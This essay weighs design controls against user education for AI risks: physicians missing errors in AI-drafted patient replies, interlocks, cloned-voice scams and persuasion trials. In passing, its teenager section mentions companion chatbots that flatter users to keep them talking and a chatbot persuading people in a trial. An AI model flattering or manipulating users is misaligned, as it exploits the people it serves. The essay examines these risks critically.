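The invented catch rate of 60% looks optimistic for this task. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, including the four faulty drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician dealt with all four. At that rate, 133 errors a month would reach the clinics' patients instead of 80.

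Four errors and 20 physicians are a small sample, and doctors may be more careful with patients they know. But 22% of the drafts in the simulation were faulty, compared with 2% in the example, and people may pay less attention when errors are rarer.

Studies of related tasks have found very different catch rates. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) discusses a simulation in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is a catch rate of about 88%, but a misheard word is probably easier to notice than missing advice.

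The next table repeats the calculation with these rates and the same invented number of errors. The warning again adds two percentage points, and the training again adds ten.

| Option | Junior clinicians (15.8% caught) | Biro and colleagues (33.4%) | Speech-recognition notes (88%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 168 | 133 | 25 |
| Standing warning | 164 | 129 | 21 |
| Training | 148 | 113 | 5 |
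| Interlock | 93 | 73 | 13 |
| No drafts for medication questions | 84 | 67 | 12 |

The design controls are much better when reviewers are poor. Training seems better when they are very good, but a ten-point gain from 88% would mean catching about four fifths of the errors that clinicians still missed. If training instead removed a quarter of the misses, as in the original example, 18 errors would remain and the interlock would again be better.

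Catch rates also depend on the type of error. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at a children's emergency department. Clinicians removed 18 of 22 unsupported statements added by an AI system, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. At the clinics, the first rate would leave 36 errors and the second 145. The clinicians in the trial had edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts, so a manager who counted edits would have thought the review was working well. Reviewers did not consider any discrepancy in the final medical records seriously consequential.

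The interlock's 90% catch rate may also be optimistic. Chen and colleagues' checker, a language model that compares each draft with replies to similar messages, found 58% to 64% of the errors that a physician found, depending on how precisely it had to identify them. An interlock with that catch rate would leave 54 to 57 errors after review. If clinicians then checked less carefully and caught 55% of errors instead of 60%, training would leave fewer errors than the interlock. A filter in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* blocked 73% to 80% of invented facts in simulated cases. An interlock with that rate would leave 48 to 51 errors. A fixed rule for checking doses might do better than either tool on its narrower task.

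The number of faulty drafts is equally uncertain. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a study in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts for hypothetical cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. Newer models are probably better. But if 7% of the clinics' drafts were that dangerous and clinicians missed two thirds of them, about 466 would reach patients each month.

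### Delay, cost and unanswered questions

Late or missing replies can also harm patients. *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026) reports that US patients wrote 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020, so clinicians have little time to spare. If waiting longer caused serious harm in one of every 500 excluded medication questions, that would add five cases a month. The exclusion would then do slightly worse than the interlock, even if nobody turned to a chatbot.

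The extra work may be modest, though. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study in which drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply. At that rate, writing 2,500 medication replies without drafts would take 14 more hours a month. If training made clinicians spend an extra 20 seconds on every draft, that would add 56 hours a month, or nearly three hours for each error prevented, and the assistant would no longer save any time.

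When an interlock blocks a sound draft, someone has to write the reply instead. Chen and colleagues' checker gave a false alarm about 7.5% of the time for each category of error. At that rate, the interlock would block 180 of the 2,400 sound medication drafts, and writing those replies at three minutes each would take nine hours. The clinics would also have to pay for the software and keep its drug list up to date.

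It isn't clear that drafts save time overall. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) reports that turnaround times were longer after the adoption of a drafting tool, although replies were faster when clinicians used the drafts. After-hours work did not fall. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations, and Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the drafts in that analysis often missed clinical context. In three early trials in Hu and colleagues' review, clinicians used only 12% to 20% of the drafts. With such low use, fewer AI errors would reach patients, but clinics would also get little benefit from the assistant.

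The clinics should therefore consider a fifth option, to stop using the assistant. That would prevent all 80 errors and leave only the ones clinicians make themselves. The main argument against stopping is that drafts may help in other ways. In one of the trials, clinicians saved no time but reported less exhaustion. The clinics could also keep the assistant only for the work where it helps most. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) reports that edits to drafts about scheduling took the most time in total because they were so frequent. Ordinary software that fills in appointment times could remove much of that work and leave clinicians more time for medication questions.

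### Measuring before choosing

The hierarchy is a good way to list the options, and without it the clinics might have considered only the warning and the training. But choosing among them depends on measuring the share of errors that concern medication, the catch rate before and after a change, and the share of excluded questions that go to chatbots.

The catch rate is the hardest to measure. Like the print shop with its refund requests, the clinics could plant errors in drafts that never reach patients. If they planted 20 and clinicians caught 12, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%, they would need about 390 planted errors before installing the interlock and another 390 afterwards. At 100 a month, that would take about eight months. They could find large problems sooner by comparing a sample of unedited drafts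 with the replies clinicians sent, as Yesil recommends for discharge summaries.

Finding out where patients take their questions is easier, because the clinics can ask them in an anonymous survey. If anywhere near a fifth go to public chatbots, the interlock is the better choice on the original figures, even though the exclusion ranks higher in the hierarchy.

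## Where user education belongs

The clinics can install an interlock on their own assistant, but not on the public chatbot that a patient uses at home. They could still teach patients which questions are risky to ask it. Education is most useful in cases like this, where nobody responsible for the patient can change the system. But companies also offer education when they could change the design and would rather not, so it matters which tasks we can fairly give it.

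### The case against relying on education

User education puts the most responsibility on users, who have the least power over the system. Only the developer can change a bad default, so users have to work around it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) support user education but expect diminishing returns from it if a system's design encourages overreliance. They add that errors become harder to notice as models improve.

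Lessons also protect people unevenly. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) gave about 2,000 US adults a three-minute video on investment fraud, the same material as text, or nothing. People with more financial knowledge and higher cognitive ability benefited more, especially from the text. Six months later, less knowledgeable people who had read the text rated their own risk of losing money to fraud lower than untrained people rated theirs, so the lesson may have left them easier to cheat. In *Can you spot a scam?*, Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023) tested common tips about phone scams on 1,000 Kenyans. The tips seemed to help only people with more education or more experience of digital payments.

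Education can also shift blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, though here the person protects the system.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which operators shut off cooling pumps and part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but part of the problem was missing equipment, which more training would not have fixed. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also left a troublesome pipe in service for weeks before it set off the accident. Elish accepts that the operators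 made things worse, but objects to treating their mistakes as the whole explanation.

A training record could make it easier for a company to blame users by arguing that they knew better. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *Ask ChatGPT*, tell chatbot users that they "remain fully responsible for the final content". That is sensible advice for someone who chose the chatbot and can check its answers, but a poor way to decide who should pay for an accident if the user had no choice and no means of checking.

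### The case for education

The best argument for user education is that a useful habit protects people from many AI systems, unlike a sandbox, which covers only one agent. Those systems include a criminal's copy of an open-weight model, on which nobody can install a filter. Users also know things that designers don't, such as what they will do with an answer and who could get hurt if it is wrong.

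Education is also quick. The clinics could send patients a short video this week, while an interlock might take months to buy and test. Education can also lead people to demand better designs, since someone who has never heard of prompt injection is unlikely to ask a supplier how an agent resists it.

### Seven tasks and their tests

Like any control that depends on behaviour, user education needs a justification. Usually, a good justification is that the user has something the designer lacks, such as knowledge of the situation, relevant expertise or the right to decide. Otherwise, education can only be a stopgap until a better control is ready. The table shows how this reasoning applies to seven tasks.

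| Task for education | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Handling hazards that no deployer controls | No company or employer that serves the user can reliably block the harm | Checking a phone call that may use a cloned voice |
| Choosing whether to use AI | The answer depends on facts that only the user has | Deciding whether to ask a chatbot about a blood test |
| Expert review | Software can't do the check, and the reviewer has the skill and time to do it | Judging whether a court case supports an argument |
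| Using other controls correctly | The control needs a skill that people can learn | Choosing which folders an agent may open |
| Noticing and reporting failures | Someone acts on reports, and other controls limit the harm if nobody notices | Reporting an odd reply from the print shop's agent |
| Accepting a risk to oneself | A competent adult understands the risk, can decline it, and bears most of it | Telling a chatbot one's own secrets |
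| Covering a gap until a fix arrives | A named person has a deadline for the fix | Checking quotes by hand until the price lookup works |

If education passes the test, it is a reasonable choice for the task, but the trials with doctors and the phishing studies are reasons to measure each time whether the lesson works. The last task is the easiest to abuse, because a temporary arrangement that costs nothing tends to become permanent. If the print shop's price lookup isn't ready by its deadline, the owner should have to decide again whether the agent may send quotes at all.

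### Cloned voices

In a cloned-voice scam, a criminal uses AI to copy someone's voice, phones a relative and demands money for an invented emergency. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes one such call. The victim isn't using an AI product, so there is no deployer to add a warning or a limit.

Teaching people to tell AI voices from human ones is unlikely to help much. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners took a cloned voice for the real person about 80% of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people did worse than chance at telling AI scam recordings from human ones. The nine who had taken security awareness courses got 60% of the recordings wrong. Listeners in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* could distinguish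 human voices from generic AI voices fairly well, but a scammer clones a particular person's voice, and the clones are likely to improve.

A better lesson is a procedure that works even if the cloned voice is perfect. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, tells people not to trust the voice and to call the person back on a number they know. Arshad's expert, a marketing professor who studies voices, recommends a family safe word. A family in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of how blind and low-vision people prove their identity to government services, had already agreed on code words without any official guidance. A safe word works only if the family has chosen one and a frightened parent remembers to ask for it, so calling back seems more dependable, though no trial appears to have compared the two.

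This kind of scam accounts for a small part of reported losses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, the FBI received 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025, and victims of AI-enabled fraud lost nearly $893 million. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that older adults lost $352 million of that. Fake family emergencies accounted for just over $5 million, or about 0.6% of the $893 million, according to the security news site SecureWorld. Many victims never report a fraud, so the true figures are probably higher.

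Banks and payment services can also act against scams, since the money has to pass through them. Japan's efforts to reduce fraud have included limits on the size of bank transfers, although *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* notes that scams remained a serious problem there. Education should therefore cover the scams that get past such limits, and banks shouldn't use it as a reason not to set limits.

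### What short lessons change

Education also seems a natural way to help people choose when to use AI. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education, and analysed results from 592 of them. One group watched an animation of nearly four minutes, another looked through seven images with the same advice, and a control group saw a poster about healthy eating. Everyone then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions, some lower-risk ("What is gout?") and some higher-risk (whether an uncle should take corticosteroids for his gout).

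*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 trial on resistance to persuasion. For about 15 minutes, 141 Americans played a language model in training, predicting words and picking the answers that would earn a reward. Another 133 watched a video about the history of AI. A chatbot then tried to persuade each person to give to a charity, hand over money for no particular cause, or book a featured hotel.

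The table separates what people knew or believed from what they said they would do and what they did. It compares trained with untrained people, using the animation group for Ayre and colleagues and the video group for Burke and colleagues.

| Trial | Knowledge and beliefs | Intentions and judgements | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayre and colleagues | Knowledge 4.13 vs 3.14 out of 5 | Intention to ask riskier questions 2.42 vs 3.12 out of 5 | Not measured |
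| Fan and colleagues | Self-rated AI literacy 55.2 vs 51.4 out of 70 | Not measured | 42% lower odds of agreeing, in simulated decisions |
| Burke and colleagues | Expected chance of losing money in a fraud 55% vs 29% | Willingness to invest in a fraud 3.2 vs 5.4 out of 10 | Not measured |
| Kubilay and colleagues | More confidence in own judgement | No clear gain in telling scams from genuine messages | Not measured |

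The most promising result in Ayre and colleagues' trial is that people were as willing as before to ask ChatGPT the lower-risk questions. The lesson seems to have taught them to tell riskier questions from safer ones, rather than to distrust ChatGPT in general. People with limited health literacy showed no sign of benefiting less, though only 103 participants were in this group. But participants answered straight after a lesson that they couldn't skip, and Ayre and colleagues caution that people may not act on their intentions. Avoiding ChatGPT probably helps someone who sees a doctor instead, but it doesn't help someone who ignores the symptom.

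Fan and colleagues came closest to measuring behaviour, although the participants knew that no real money would change hands. Trained participants had 42% lower odds of agreeing to a request (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96), so if half of untrained people agreed, about 37% of trained people would. The estimate is imprecise, and nobody retested the participants later. The rise in AI literacy didn't explain the fall in persuasion, so an employer can't assume that staff with better literacy scores are harder to manipulate. The tutorial's examples of manipulation may have mattered more than its explanation of how models work. Trained participants also agreed less often to requests for the charity, and the researchers acknowledge that the tutorial may make people resist good requests as well as bad ones.

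Similarly, the Kenyan tips helped people recognise more scams but also led them to reject more genuine messages, so overall accuracy didn't clearly improve. One tip was to look for spelling and grammar mistakes, which a scammer with a language model can easily avoid. People were more likely to reject genuine messages that had features the tips warned about. Banks could fix that without user education by changing how they write to customers.

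In Burke and colleagues' trial, the lesson had only a small effect on people's willingness to make a legitimate investment, but its benefit was gone after six months unless they got a reminder halfway through. A company that relies on such a lesson therefore has to keep repeating it, and should include the cost of repetition when comparing education with a design change.

A 2014 field experiment by Scheibe and colleagues provides better evidence on behaviour. Volunteers phoned past fraud victims to warn them about particular scams. Burke and colleagues report that the warnings made people more resistant to a fraudulent sales call two to four weeks later, especially when the call used the scheme they had been warned about. Past victims may be unusually willing to listen, and phoning people one by one is expensive.

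Practice seems to help people spot scams, as it did with fake images. *Yes, You Can be Trained to Detect Imposter Scams*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, reports that people who took interactive training spotted scams better than people who read about them. *ImmuniFraug* (2026), a simulation in which students talk to an AI scammer, raised their awareness of fraud and their confidence, though the added confidence is welcome only if their judgement also improves.

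### A teenager, a lawyer and an office worker

Education is a poor safeguard to rely on for a 15-year-old who confides in a companion chatbot. The company controls the hazard, the user isn't an adult, and a lesson is least likely to work in a crisis, when the user needs it most. Wang and Kantarcioglu mention a teenager's suicide reportedly linked to a chatbot, and they advise users to keep up real friendships and set boundaries. That is good advice, but a lonely teenager may be using the chatbot because they don't have those friendships.

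The company should first have a working age check, block replies that encourage self-harm, and bring in a human when a conversation suggests danger. It should also stop the chatbot from flattering users to keep them talking, a tactic that Wang and Kantarcioglu say companies use. After that, it is fair to teach teenagers what a chatbot is, how to report a disturbing reply and when to tell an adult about a friend, but it still isn't fair to expect a distressed child to recognise manipulation.

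A lawyer who uses AI to write a court brief can bear much more of the responsibility. Ibrahim and colleagues describe lawyers who unknowingly submitted six citations to nonexistent cases. A lawyer usually has the expertise to check a citation and the authority to leave it out, and the client suffers if nobody does. It is therefore reasonable to train lawyers to check citations.

Software can check whether a case exists, so the drafting tool should look up every citation in a legal database, block any it can't find and link to the rest. The lawyer can then spend the time judging whether each case supports the argument, which is harder to automate. The firm also has to allow enough time for this. A junior lawyer with an hour to check 200 citations has 18 seconds for each and, however well trained, would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for errors they had too little time to catch.

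An office worker who supervises an agent is somewhere in between. Suppose the print shop's owner tells an employee to watch the email agent and approve its actions. The employee didn't choose the agent and can't change its permissions. If an approval request shows only the name of a script, the employee is in much the same position as the operators at Three Mile Island, who had to judge the water level in the reactor core from the level in a different tank.

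Before blaming an employee for a bad approval, the owner should have limited what the agent can reach, made its changes reversible where possible, and ensured that each approval request shows what will happen. The employee should also have a manageable number of requests and be allowed to stop the agent without asking. Once these conditions are met, it is fair to expect the employee to learn what normal work looks like, refuse requests that don't fit, and report them. Meeting the EU's AI-literacy duty doesn't make that expectation fair, because a course might satisfy the duty without any of these changes.

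### Whether design controls are paternalistic

A common worry about putting design first is that it is paternalistic, restricting people for their own good whether or not they agree. Someone who can't afford a doctor might reasonably prefer a chatbot's imperfect reading of a blood test to none. A developer that blocks the question, rather than explaining the risk, takes that choice away from the patient.

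The reply is that education alone leaves the people least able to use it unprotected. Burke and colleagues' less knowledgeable readers had the same text as everyone else, and it may have left them worse off. The freedom to take an informed risk is worth little to people who didn't understand the information.

The objection that design controls are paternalistic doesn't apply to most of them, because they don't stop users from doing anything they want to do. The print shop's customers don't want the agent to leak their addresses, and a lawyer doesn't want to cite a case that doesn't exist. Controls that protect other people aren't paternalistic either. The objection is strong only when a control stops a competent adult from taking an understood risk that falls mainly on that adult.

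The reply has a weakness too, because restrictions can also harm vulnerable people. Ayre and colleagues note that people with limited health literacy, and those who don't speak the main language of their country, are more likely to use these tools for health. They have the most to gain from free, simple and translated information, so a block on all health questions would hurt many of the people it was meant to protect. Some blind people in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* rely on the phone to deal with government offices. An office that stopped accepting voice checks because voices can be cloned would shut them out unless it first offered another method they could use.

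These problems are reasons to keep limits narrow and to let adults change the defaults when the risk is their own. A health chatbot could answer general questions freely but refer questions about doses to a pharmacist unless the user chooses to continue. If 5% of users did so, the other 95% would be protected without having to learn anything, and the developer could explain the risk to the 5% just before they went ahead. But someone in a crisis may be especially likely to override a limit, so users should not be able to turn off a block on encouraging self-harm.
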